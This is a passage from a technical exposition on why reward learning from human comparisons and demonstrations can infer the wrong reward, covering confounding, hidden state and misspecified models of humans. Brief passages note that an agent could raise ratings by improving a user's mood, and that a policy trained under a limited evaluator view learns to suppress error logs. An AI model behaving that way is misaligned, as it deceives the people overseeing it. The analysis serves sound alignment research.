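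$$0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 32\%$$

of the comparisons. But if experts write 90% of the niche questions, it wins

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%.$$

The learner concludes that answers to niche questions should contain jargon. This suits most people who currently ask them, but it stops working when other people start to ask, such as patients just diagnosed with a rare disease.

To state the conditions that rule this out, write $L(x; y, y')$ for the choice a person would make if they saw prompt $x$ with responses $y$ and $y'$. The capital letters $X, Y, Y'$ stand for the prompt and responses they actually see. **Unconfoundedness** requires

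$$L(x; y, y') \perp (X, Y, Y'),$$

which means that the comparison a person gets carries no information about what they would choose. Randomly assigned prompts would satisfy this. If the learner knows each user's objective $C$, the condition only has to hold among users with the same objective. **Overlap** then requires

$$0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y' = y' \mid C = c) < 1,$$

so that users with every objective have some chance of judging every comparison. No dataset comes close to covering all possible texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the condition to underlying features of the texts, such as topic or tone, and assume that these features capture everything about a text that affects its reward.

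They tested what happens when overlap fails using HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset from Anthropic. Some of its labels reflect which response is more helpful, and others reflect which is less harmful, mostly for different kinds of prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already added synthetic labels that judge each pair by the other objective. This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to control how often the type of prompt matched the evaluator's objective. They trained reward models on 30,000 comparisons, using small networks on top of text representations from Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024. The reward models received the objective as an input. The simplest design produced these accuracies:

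| Training prompts that match the objective | Accuracy on matching test pairs | Accuracy on mismatched test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% |
| 70% | 62.5% | 58.4% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% |

At 50%, the prompt type is random, so there is no confounding. At 100%, as in the original dataset, nobody judges a harmful prompt for helpfulness or an ordinary one for harmlessness. Accuracy on matching pairs rose with confounding, so a developer who tested only on the usual held-out data would have seen an improvement. Two more elaborate designs, which aimed to separate features of the text from the evaluator's objective, did better on mismatched pairs as long as the training data contained some. At 100%, they scored 53.8% and 53.5%, slightly below the simple design.

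These effects may differ in size in larger reward models. Even without confounding, the simple design was right only about 60% of the time, and the experiment didn't include policy training. Real datasets usually don't record what the user was trying to achieve, which makes them harder in that respect.

Overlap can be thin without being absent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar showed this with UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. They labelled pairs by a weighted sum of the two scores, with a quarter of the weight on truthfulness. To learn the weights, the reward model needs pairs where one response is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences in score are normally distributed with correlation $\rho$, such pairs make up

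$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

of the data, which is half at $\rho = 0$ but only 14% at $\rho = 0.9$. As the correlation in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on these conflicting pairs fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. Accuracy on test pairs with the same correlation as the training data barely moved, from 69.3% to 67.6%. In the full dataset the correlation is 0.63, so this isn't an artificial worry. More data would eventually help in this case, because the informative pairs are rare, not missing.

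### Evaluators whose state changes as they read

A user's expertise stays fixed during a conversation, but their mood and patience may change. Kausik and colleagues model such changes with an internal state $u_h$ at each step $h$, which can depend on everything that has happened so far, including the user's earlier internal states. The user's satisfaction at that step is $r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h)$. The learner never observes the internal state or the satisfaction, only feedback that depends on the satisfaction. When the user compares two interactions, the feedback depends on the difference in satisfaction between them.

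The same sentence can get different feedback from an amused reader and a frustrated one. If a chatbot makes a mistake and then gives a good answer, a reader who is still irritated by the mistake may rate the answer lower. A reward model that scores the answer alone would attribute the low rating to the answer.

Kausik and colleagues use a combination lock to show how much can depend on history. Someone turns the dial and listens for a click at each digit, but the lock clicks only if every digit so far is correct, and some clicks are too faint to hear. If the lock has three digits with ten options each, there are 100 ways to enter the first two, and the correct final digit can produce a click after only one of them. The observable state is the same in all 100 cases, which makes this an extreme case of state aliasing. A reward model without memory would have to give the final digit the same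 score every time.

The learner doesn't need to know the person's internal state. Kausik and colleagues prove that a policy's expected reward stays the same if we replace the internal state with its probability distribution given the visible history. A reward model that reads the whole history could therefore be sufficient in principle. But the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the interaction, so they also develop learning algorithms that partly avoid this problem when the internal states have a simple structure.

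Unlike expertise or income, a user's internal state can change in response to the agent's actions. An agent could raise its later scores by improving its answers or by putting the user in a good mood. Kausik and colleagues treat satisfaction as the reward, so both methods count as success in their model. A developer who wanted accurate answers would have to treat the user's mood as a source of error.

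## Do demonstrations avoid these problems?

A demonstrator performs the task instead of judging someone else's attempt, so nobody has to guess from a log whether it went well. But the learner still has to infer a reward from the demonstrator's choices, and this takes more assumptions than learning from comparisons. Someone who compares two recordings chooses between finished trajectories, whereas a demonstrator chooses each action based on what they expect to follow, so the learner needs to know how far ahead they plan, what they believe will happen and how often they make mistakes.

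Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes a noisily rational policy, also called a Boltzmann policy:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ plus the discounted value $V$ of the state it leads to. When there are two actions, this is the Bradley-Terry model with $Q$ in place of the return. The learner searches for the reward whose policy best fits the recorded actions.

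### Why one demonstrator is not enough

A commuter can take the coast road or the motorway. The coast road is $x$ points more pleasant, and it leads to a destination worth $y$ points more, one step later. At $\beta = 1$, the log-odds of taking the coast road are $x + \gamma y$. Suppose that $\gamma = 0.95$ and that the commuter takes the coast road 95% of the time, which gives log-odds of 2.9. Many rewards fit this behaviour, but they make different predictions about what would happen if the two roads swapped destinations:

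| $x$ (road) | $y$ (destination) | Coast road now | Coast road after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 2 | 95% | 29% |
| 0 | 3.05 | 95% | 5% |

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out how far this ambiguity extends. They assume that the learner knows the demonstrator's policy exactly, along with $\beta$, $\gamma$ and the workings of the environment. (Their $V$ includes a bonus for randomness, which makes the Boltzmann policy exactly optimal.) For any function $v$ of the state, the reward

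$$r(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\ln \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s') \mid s,a]$$

produces the same policy. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find, but the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves one free number per state.

This is potential shaping again, and it does no harm while the environment stays the same. It can do harm in a different environment because the formula depends on where each action led in the original one.

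A second demonstrator can settle the matter. If another commuter has the same reward but a discount factor of 0.25, and takes the coast road 82% of the time, their log-odds are 1.5. Subtracting $x + 0.25y = 1.5$ from $x + 0.95y = 2.9$ gives $y = 2$ and $x = 1$. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two environments, determine the reward up to a constant if the pair is "value-distinguishing". This means that

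$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[w(s') \mid s,a] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\tilde{\mathbb{E}}[\tilde w(s') \mid s,a] \quad \text{for all } s, a$$

holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant, where the tildes mark the second setting. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition in terms of shaping: the reward stays ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn it into the same new reward. This is unlikely when actions have varied effects, because there are then many more equations than unknowns.

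Cao and colleagues tried this on a random problem with ten states and five actions. From all six random starting points, fitting one policy at $\gamma = 0.95$ reproduced that policy almost perfectly but gave the wrong reward. Adding a policy at $\gamma = 0.25$ recovered the reward up to a constant, with a small numerical error.

One policy is sometimes enough to identify the reward. When the reward depends only on the state and each action has only one possible outcome, the reward is identifiable if a chain of links connects all the states. Two states are linked if the agent could go to either of them from the same state.

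In practice, the learner estimates policies from limited data, and small errors in those estimates can cause large errors in the inferred reward if the two settings are too similar. It is also hard to find two people who differ in patience but want exactly the same things.

### Separating the planner from the reward

The analysis so far assumes a known model of how the demonstrator chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case where this model is unknown. They describe a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward into a policy. The learner observes only the policy $p(R)$.

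Someone buys a coffee every morning. They may like coffee and choose rationally, or they may hate coffee and always do what is worst by their own standards. For any planner $p$, define the opposite planner by $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R),$$

so the two people act identically. Watching them in more environments doesn't help, because the equation holds in every one. Other pairs fit as well, such as a person who wants nothing and acts this way regardless, or one who gets a point for whatever they happen to do.

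Choosing the simplest explanation may not identify the true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. Reversing both takes only two minus signs, so the coffee-hater's program is about as long as the coffee-lover's. The program for the person who wants nothing is shorter still, because it needs to contain little beyond the policy itself. A realistic account would probably need a longer program, because it would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision, but this is a conjecture. All of these comparisons assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any pair a short program.

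Without an assumption about the planner, any policy an agent adopts incurs at least half of the worst possible loss under some reward compatible with the evidence.

But almost nobody proposes inferring preferences without any assumptions. Requiring $\beta > 0$ already rules out the coffee-hater in a one-step choice, where reversing the reward produces the same behaviour only if $\beta$ changes sign too. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that a few assumptions of this kind might be enough to infer the rest from data. They point out that people routinely judge what others want, and often agree, so people must already share some assumptions. They show that these assumptions must come from somewhere other than the recorded behaviour. Chan and colleagues' results on biased demonstrators showed that even irrational behaviour can be informative, given the right model of human choice.

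### When the model of the demonstrator is slightly wrong

No model of human choice will be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that even a tiny error in the model can produce a very large error in the reward. Suppose a person chooses any number between 0 and 1, where a reward parameter $\theta$ near 1 favours high numbers and a $\theta$ near 0 favours low ones. The person picks 0.9, and the learner infers a high $\theta$. But suppose the real person matches the learner's model except that, if $\theta$ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely to pick a number within a minute interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, the model is almost perfect by the usual measure, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence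 between the person's choice probabilities and the model's. Yet a choice of 0.9 is now overwhelming evidence for a tiny $\theta$, while the learner still infers a high one. Hong and colleagues proved that some demonstrator like this exists for any dataset with continuous actions.

Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the recorded actions. Hong and colleagues therefore add a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward parameter rises, an action that has started to lose favour can't regain it, and the log-probability of each action curves downwards at some minimum rate $c$. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most

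$$\frac{2}{c} \times (\text{average KL divergence between the person and the model}).$$

If the divergence is 0.01 and $c = 0.5$, the bound on the squared error is 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. At $c = 0.005$ the bound is 4, which is useless for a parameter between 0 and 1. The bound also weakens for people who plan far ahead. When the model has the wrong discount factor, the limit on the divergence contains the term $1/[(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)]$, which is about 10,000 when the assumed and actual discount factors are both close to 0.99.

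Their experiments were more encouraging. In small grid worlds and a game about landing a spacecraft, the error in the inferred reward stayed small when the error in the model of the demonstrator was small. They also recorded ten people playing the landing game, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the reward improved steadily as its model of the players moved from near-perfect play towards a policy that imitated them. However, each experiment had only one unknown number to infer, such as the position of the landing pad.

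Skalse and Abate (2024) are much more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, they conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which real data rarely provide, and leave it unclear when log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by squared distance. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 produces a large distance without changing how it ranks policies, while flipping the sign of a very small reward reverses the ranking but produces almost no distance. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies identically.

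The choice of measure accounts for some of the disagreement. Suppose a noisily rational person would choose $A$ over $B$ 51% of the time, but a slight habit lowers this to 49%. At $\beta = 1$ the inferred reward gap moves from 0.04 to −0.04, so the squared error is tiny. On Skalse and Abate's measure the error is 1, the maximum, because the order has reversed. The reversal matters little if the person hardly cares which option they get, but it could matter a great deal if they care a lot and choose erratically. It is impossible to tell which is true from their choices alone.

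The learner can also be wrong about which options the person could choose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who couldn't evaluate a cheaper package on its merits. A robot that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the person's choice is the worst, under the true reward, of the options the robot assumes were available, so the robot learns the opposite reward. Some of these errors do much less harm than others, so a designer who is unsure what the options were might be able to choose the assumption that would do less harm if wrong.

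### What the demonstrator did not know

Hidden facts also make demonstrations harder to interpret, and the right way to handle them depends on whether the demonstrator or the learner lacked them. Suppose a driver slows down at a blind corner with a 10% chance that someone is crossing behind it. Slowing down loses 1 point and hitting a pedestrian loses 100, so driving on would lose 10 points on average. The road turns out to be empty. A learner that has an overhead view and assumes the driver could also see the empty road will infer that the driver likes slowing down.

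Choi and Kim (2011) modelled the expert as an agent in a partially observable environment. The agent acts on its belief about the hidden state, so the learner has to explain each action by what the agent believed at the time.

### What the recording leaves out

In other cases the demonstrator saw everything, and the learner's recording is incomplete or wrong. Suresh and Doshi (2021), in *Marginal MAP Estimation for Inverse RL under Occlusion with Observer Noise*, developed a method for a robot that watches a person sort onions on a conveyor belt. Other workers sometimes block the camera, and the vision system makes mistakes. The learner knows which frames are blocked and how often each kind of mistake occurs. It also knows how the task works, apart from the reward, which is a weighted sum of features such as "blemished onion placed in bin". The method estimates the weights $\theta$ as follows:

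1. The learner starts from a prior distribution over the weights and draws a first guess.
2. It computes the Boltzmann policy that a person with those weights would follow.
3. For each recording $o$, it considers the complete trajectories that could have produced it. A search forwards and backwards from the visible frames narrows down what could have happened in the blocked ones.
4. It adds up the probabilities of these trajectories, each multiplied by the chance that the camera would have recorded what it did:

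$$P(o \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid \theta) \prod_{t\ \text{visible}} P(o_t \mid s_t, a_t).$$

5. It adjusts the weights to increase this probability multiplied by the prior, and repeats from step 2 until the weights settle.

Suppose the camera loses sight of the person just after they inspect a blemished onion, and next sees them reaching for a new one. They must have put the first onion in the bin or back on the belt. The learner keeps both possibilities and weights them by how likely each is under the current reward estimate.

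The researchers recorded 12 demonstrations, with an average of four blocked states each and mistakes in about 30% of observations. A robot arm then sorted 50 artificial onions with the learned policy. For comparison, it did the same with a policy from an earlier method that fills in the missing parts differently. The researchers had extended that method to allow for camera noise.

| Method | Blemished onions binned | Good onions binned | Blemished onions left on the belt | Precision | Recall |
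|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method | 23 | 2 | 7 | 0.92 | 0.767 |
| Earlier method | 16 | 10 | 9 | 0.615 | 0.64 |

Precision is the share of binned onions that were blemished, and recall is the share of blemished onions that the robot binned. The robot sorted 41 of the 50 onions correctly with the new method and 31 with the earlier one. Each policy was tested once, and the counts imply 30 blemished onions in one run and 25 in the other. The new method also made smaller errors in a simulation where a drone tracks a fugitive through a forest.

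### The missing pedestrian

Suresh and Doshi's learner had a list of everything that could be hidden. Without such a list, a learner can make serious mistakes even when the demonstrator behaves perfectly. Suppose a driver stops at a crossing only when a pedestrian is there, and the recording shows the car and the road but leaves out pedestrians. The reward is 0 for stopping, 1 for driving over an empty crossing, and −100 for driving on when someone is crossing.

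If someone is crossing half the time, the driver stops in half of the recordings. All these recordings look the same up to the moment of choice, so a learner that assumes a Boltzmann policy at $\beta = 1$ infers a gap of

$$\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} = 0$$

between driving on and stopping. It concludes that the driver is indifferent, although always driving on would be worth $0.5 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 100 = -49.5$ points on average. If someone is crossing only 10% of the time, the learner infers that driving on is better by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ points, when always driving on is really worth −9.1. More recordings would only make the learner surer of these figures. Giving the trained car a pedestrian sensor wouldn't help either, because the learned reward takes no account of pedestrians.

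Telling the learner that pedestrians exist helps, but it may not be enough. If someone is crossing half the time, a driver who stops only when the road is empty would produce the same recordings as one who stops only for pedestrians. To distinguish the two, the learner needs some evidence of the pedestrian in the data or an assumption that drivers avoid hitting people.

### Copying the behaviour instead

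A learner could use behavioural cloning, which means copying the actions directly without inferring a reward. At the half-busy crossing, the copy would stop half the time, at random. It would drive at a pedestrian in a quarter of all cases and stop at an empty crossing in another quarter.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a similar example in which a drone films motorway traffic from above and can't see the tail lights that drivers respond to. In the simplest version, the expert always earns a reward of 1, and an imitator that exactly matches the expert's recorded behaviour earns 0.5.

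The tail light is a confounder, like the user's expertise in the previous section, because it influences both the driver's action and its result. Zhang and colleagues prove when copying is safe, given a causal diagram that shows which variables influence which. Their π-backdoor criterion requires a set of observed variables that accounts for every connection between the action and the reward other than the effect of the action itself. If such a set exists, copying the expert's choices given those variables earns the expert's average reward. If none exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee success, although the particular numbers in the data sometimes make it possible. Copying would therefore work if the hidden tail light affected the driver's decision but had no other effect on the outcome.

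More recent experiments apply this idea to harder tasks. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robots to walk through mazes. In the ant mazes, a four-legged robot's expert knows which way it is facing, while the imitator has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also pushes the robot, so compass readings help to predict the expert's movements until the wind changes. The humanoid mazes replace the wind with earth tremors and the compass with a vibration sensor. Tagor and colleagues compared standard methods, which use every input, with versions that leave out the misleading sensor. Two of these, SQIL and IQ-Learn, come from inverse reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates after the wind or tremors changed:

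| Maze | Expert | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

The last maze provides little evidence because even the expert nearly always failed. The difference is large in the others, but it didn't show during training. The standard versions did about as well as the causal ones while the wind and tremors stayed as they were in the demonstrations. Similarly, held-out comparisons failed to expose the bad reward models in earlier sections. The causal versions also need someone to supply a correct diagram, which determines what they leave out.

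Another approach looks for information about the hidden fact in the earlier part of the trajectory. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) covers both facts that only the expert sees and noise that neither the expert nor the imitator sees. Its method uses earlier parts of each trajectory as instruments, which are variables that affect what the imitator observes now but are unrelated to the current noise. The method beat earlier causal methods on simulated control tasks.

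Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use past observations as stand-ins for a hidden context, such as a patient's frailty, that the doctor knew but the records omit. Their problem is easier than inverse reinforcement learning because the records include the rewards. In a simulated clinic, the resulting policy earned about 1.4% more reward than one that ignored the hidden context. Their theorem doesn't strictly cover that clinic because it requires an invertible matrix between the previous observation and the full state, and the clinic has four possible observations but eight full states.

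They also point out that the method fails if the context is redrawn at every step. Earlier observations carry some information about frailty because it persists, but they carry none about a pedestrian who steps out independently of everything that came before.

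## Can more data recover the true reward?

Whether more data helps depends on where the error comes from. It would not help the learner whose recordings leave out pedestrians, but it is the right remedy in other cases.

Take two trajectories whose returns differ by 2 points, and an evaluator who follows the Bradley-Terry model at $\beta = 1$ and compares them $n$ times. The learner's estimate of the gap varies by chance, with a standard error of

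$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}}, \qquad p = 0.88.$$

The standard error of the estimate is about 0.31 after 100 comparisons and 0.03 after 10,000. If 10% of the labels are reversed and the learner doesn't allow for this, the estimate settles at 1.42, as in the section on wrong labels, and extra comparisons only narrow the spread around that value. Hidden state can also leave several rewards that fit unlimited data equally well, even if the learner models the evaluator perfectly.

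### Errors that average out

Pukdee and colleagues list proofs from the past two decades that the usual fitting procedure converges on the true rewards when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. How much a policy gains from the extra comparisons is a separate question. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, treat policy training as picking the best response from a pool. If the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_R$, the best of $n$ beats the average by at most $\sigma_R\sqrt{2\ln n}$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ responses, of which perhaps only a fraction $f$ are relevant to a given prompt. The average gain in true reward is therefore at most

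$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2fM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the limit on the policy's KL divergence from its starting model. The formula suggests that $K$ should grow roughly with $\ln M$. A smaller $K$ wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks letting the policy exploit errors in the reward model.

To test the predicted trend, the researchers treated the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. Each smaller model then selected the response it scored highest among $N$ responses to each new prompt, with $N$ up to 8,192, and the researchers recorded the highest average true reward across all values of $N$. For the smallest reward model, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for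 a curve based on $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for one based on $M$.

Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The trend persisted, but the fit was looser, at 95.1% for the smallest reward model and 96.3% for the one with 1.7 billion parameters. They suspect that averaging out the noise takes more comparisons. Their theory predicts the trend under noise only once the dataset is large enough. The fit percentages describe the shape of the curve, so they don't show how much the noise reduced the reward. Finding the peak also required the true reward, which a developer would not have.

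This noise has exactly the form the learner assumes, so the only difficulty it creates is random variation. If uniform flips had reversed the same share of labels, 33.6%, no estimated gap could have exceeded 0.68, however many comparisons the learner had.

Even under these favourable conditions, improvement is slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by about 1.02. If the curve continued to hold, another improvement of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

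### Errors in the model of the evaluator

*Mind the Gap* (2026) extends the analysis to choices that don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, but this adds extra terms to the error bounds. These terms depend on how well any available reward function could match the true choice probabilities, so collecting more labels doesn't shrink them.

Suppose evaluators prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, each 60% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles can occur when different attributes dominate different comparisons. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit gives the options equal rewards and predicts 50% for every pair. A million comparisons would clearly contradict that prediction, but the best fit would stay the same.

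A wrong model of the evaluator can fit the labels perfectly, as it did in the software assistant example, where the evaluator saw only a log. The learner still inferred the wrong reward. To correct this, it would need to know what the evaluator believed on seeing each log. If it knew this exactly, its model of the evaluator would be right, and the remaining question would be whether the labels contain enough information to identify the reward.

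### What hidden state leaves open

Two outcomes, $X$ and $Y$, look identical to an evaluator who considers them equally likely. A third outcome, $Z$, is easy to recognise. Fix its value at 6, since choices reveal only differences. At $\beta = 1$, the evaluator prefers the shared appearance of $X$ and $Y$ to $Z$ 27% of the time, so the learner correctly infers that this appearance is worth 5 on average. All of these rewards fit:

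| Value of X | Value of Y | Average of X and Y | Value of Z | Best outcome to aim for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 | Z |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 6 | X |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 6 | Y |

If the true values are 10 and 0 but the learner estimates them as 0 and 10, the policy will produce $Y$ every time and get a true reward of 0. Values of 1,005 and −995 would fit the feedback just as well, so the feedback doesn't limit how large the learner's error can be.

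Lang and colleagues proved that two return functions lead to the same feedback exactly when the difference between them, averaged over the evaluator's belief, is the same constant whatever the evaluator observes. Even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator, a learner can't choose between two such functions without a further assumption.

To write this with matrices, let $\mathbf{B}$ have a row for each possible observation and a column for each trajectory, with the evaluator's beliefs as its entries. Multiplying $\mathbf{B}$ by the list of returns $G$ gives the average return that the evaluator assigns to each observation. In the example,

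$$\mathbf{B} = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf{B}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The kernel of $\mathbf{B}$, written $\ker \mathbf{B}$, is the set of changes to the returns that $\mathbf{B}$ maps to zero. Here it consists of the multiples of $(1, -1, 0)$. Adding five times that vector to $(5, 5, 6)$ gives $(10, 0, 6)$.

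Not every list of returns is possible, because a return is a sum of rewards for individual states, and trajectories share states. Let $\Gamma$ be the matrix that turns a reward function into its returns, and let $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$ be the set of all return functions it can produce. The ambiguity is the overlap of the two sets,

$$\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im}\Gamma,$$

and a return function $\tilde G$ fits the feedback if and only if $\tilde G = G + G' + c$, where $G'$ belongs to the ambiguity and $c$ is a constant.

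As in the fully observed case, equal choice probabilities imply equal gaps, so $\mathbf{B}\tilde G$ and $\mathbf{B}G$ differ by a constant $c$. Each row of $\mathbf{B}$ sums to 1, so $\mathbf{B}$ leaves constants unchanged, and therefore $\mathbf{B}(\tilde G - G - c) = 0$. The difference $\tilde G - G - c$ also lies in $\operatorname{im}\Gamma$, because reward functions can produce each of $\tilde G$, $G$ and $c$. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

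These rewards may have different best policies, unlike the equally well-fitting rewards left by potential shaping in the first section, which all had the same best policy. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, and both versions are truly worth 11 points. If the evaluator considers them equally likely, a reward of 21 points for success with errors suppressed and 1 point for success with normal logging fits the feedback just as well. A policy trained on that reward would suppress errors. Lang and colleagues simulated a learner given the evaluator's exact belief, and in one setting its policy still hid errors. They also constructed a case where a reward that fits all the feedback leads to a worse policy than ignoring the evaluator's limited view.

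Unrecorded differences between evaluators can have a similar effect. Suppose half of them rank three options $A, B, C$ and the other half rank them $C, B, A$. Every pair then splits evenly, as it would if half ranked them $B, C, A$ and the other half $A, C, B$. Yet $B$ is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of half the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a result that identifying such a mixture of preferences requires rankings of three or more responses, not just pairwise choices. In this example, recording which labels came from the same person would also be enough.

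### When the ambiguity vanishes

If the evaluator sees everything, the kernel of $\mathbf{B}$ contains only zero and there is no ambiguity. If the evaluator sees too little to tell some trajectories apart, and each trajectory always produces the same observations, $\mathbf{B}$ has fewer rows than columns, so its kernel must also contain nonzero changes. The ambiguity then disappears only if no reward function could produce any of these changes.

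This happens in the NumPy example. Only two sessions share a log there, one in which the assistant silently installs NumPy after Python and one in which it skips NumPy. Because returns are sums, the learner can work out the value of skipping from sessions that the evaluator recognises:

$$G(\text{Python only}) = G(\text{Python, then NumPy fails}) + G(\text{nothing}) - G(\text{NumPy fails without Python}).$$

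The penalty for the failure cancels. Suppose the evaluator is 90% confident that a silent log means success, and their choices imply that they value such a log 4.5 points more than skipping. A silent success must then be worth $4.5/0.9 = 5$ points more than skipping, which is correct.

Random errors in what the evaluator sees can do less damage than a fixed blind spot. In the earlier example, $X$ and $Y$ are worth 10 and 0. If the evaluator sees an indicator of the outcome that is right 90% of the time, they expect $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ points when it shows $X$ and 1 point when it shows $Y$. The learner divides the observed gap of 8 by $0.9 - 0.1$ to recover the true gap of 10.

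Lang and colleagues prove a general version for evaluators who use Bayes' rule and don't rule out any trajectory in advance. If the learner knows how the noise works and the noise is mathematically invertible, unlimited choices determine the return function up to a constant. This holds even if the learner doesn't know what the evaluator saw each time. Invertibility requires more than a different pattern of observations for each trajectory. If one trajectory's pattern is the average of two others', the noise isn't invertible and the guarantee fails.

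In practice, the learner will have the evaluator's belief slightly wrong. When there is no ambiguity, small errors of this kind cause only small errors in the inferred returns. Let $\delta$ be the size of the error in $\mathbf{B}$. For small enough $\delta$, Lang and colleagues show that

$$\|\tilde G - G\| \le \delta\,\|G\|\,Q,$$

where $Q$ depends on $\mathbf{B}$ and grows quickly as $\mathbf{B}$ comes closer to losing information. The same bound applies to the error in any policy's average return.

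The effect of a small error in the assumed accuracy of the indicator depends on $Q$. If the indicator's accuracy is 90% and the learner assumes 89%, the inferred gap is $8/0.78 \approx 10.3$ instead of 10. If its accuracy is only 52%, the two readings appear 0.4 points apart. A learner that assumes 51% then infers a gap of $0.4/0.02 = 20$, and one that assumes 49% infers −20, which reverses the preference. More labels would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but would not correct either mistake.

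### When the learner has to estimate beliefs

Lang and colleagues' learner knows the full trajectories and the evaluator's belief. Zolnouri and Cayci study a learner that sees only observations, which is the setting where state aliasing occurs. It must work out the beliefs itself, from a model of the environment that it also has to learn:

1. **Estimate the dynamics.** The learner starts with recordings of actions and observations. It guesses the hidden states using its current model, adjusts the model to make those guesses more likely, and repeats. The resulting model gives the probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ of each next state and the probability $\Phi(o \mid s)$ of each observation.
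2. **Filter the beliefs.** For every trajectory in the preference data, it updates a belief one step at a time. It predicts the next state, then reweights the prediction by how well each state explains the new observation:
$$b_{t+1}(s') \propto \Phi(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s).$$
3. **Build trajectory features.** It averages the features of each state and action under the belief, adds them up along each trajectory, and takes the difference between the two trajectories in a comparison.
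4. **Fit the reward.** It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features and finds the weights that best explain the labels under the Bradley-Terry model, subject to a limit on their size.

An error in the learner's dynamics model carries through to its estimates of reward features. Suppose the learner is 90% sure that a robot's spoon is full when something knocks the arm, and that food stays on the spoon after 30% of knocks. The probability that the spoon is still full falls to 27%. A force sensor then gives a "light" reading, which it does for 30% of full spoons and 80% of empty ones, and the probability falls to 12%. A learner that assumes food stays on after half of all knocks would instead calculate 23%. If the robot now tips the spoon, that learner's estimate of the food delivered is nearly twice what it should be.

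Such errors could build up over a long trajectory, because every update uses the same faulty model. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that the expected error stays bounded if

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1.$$

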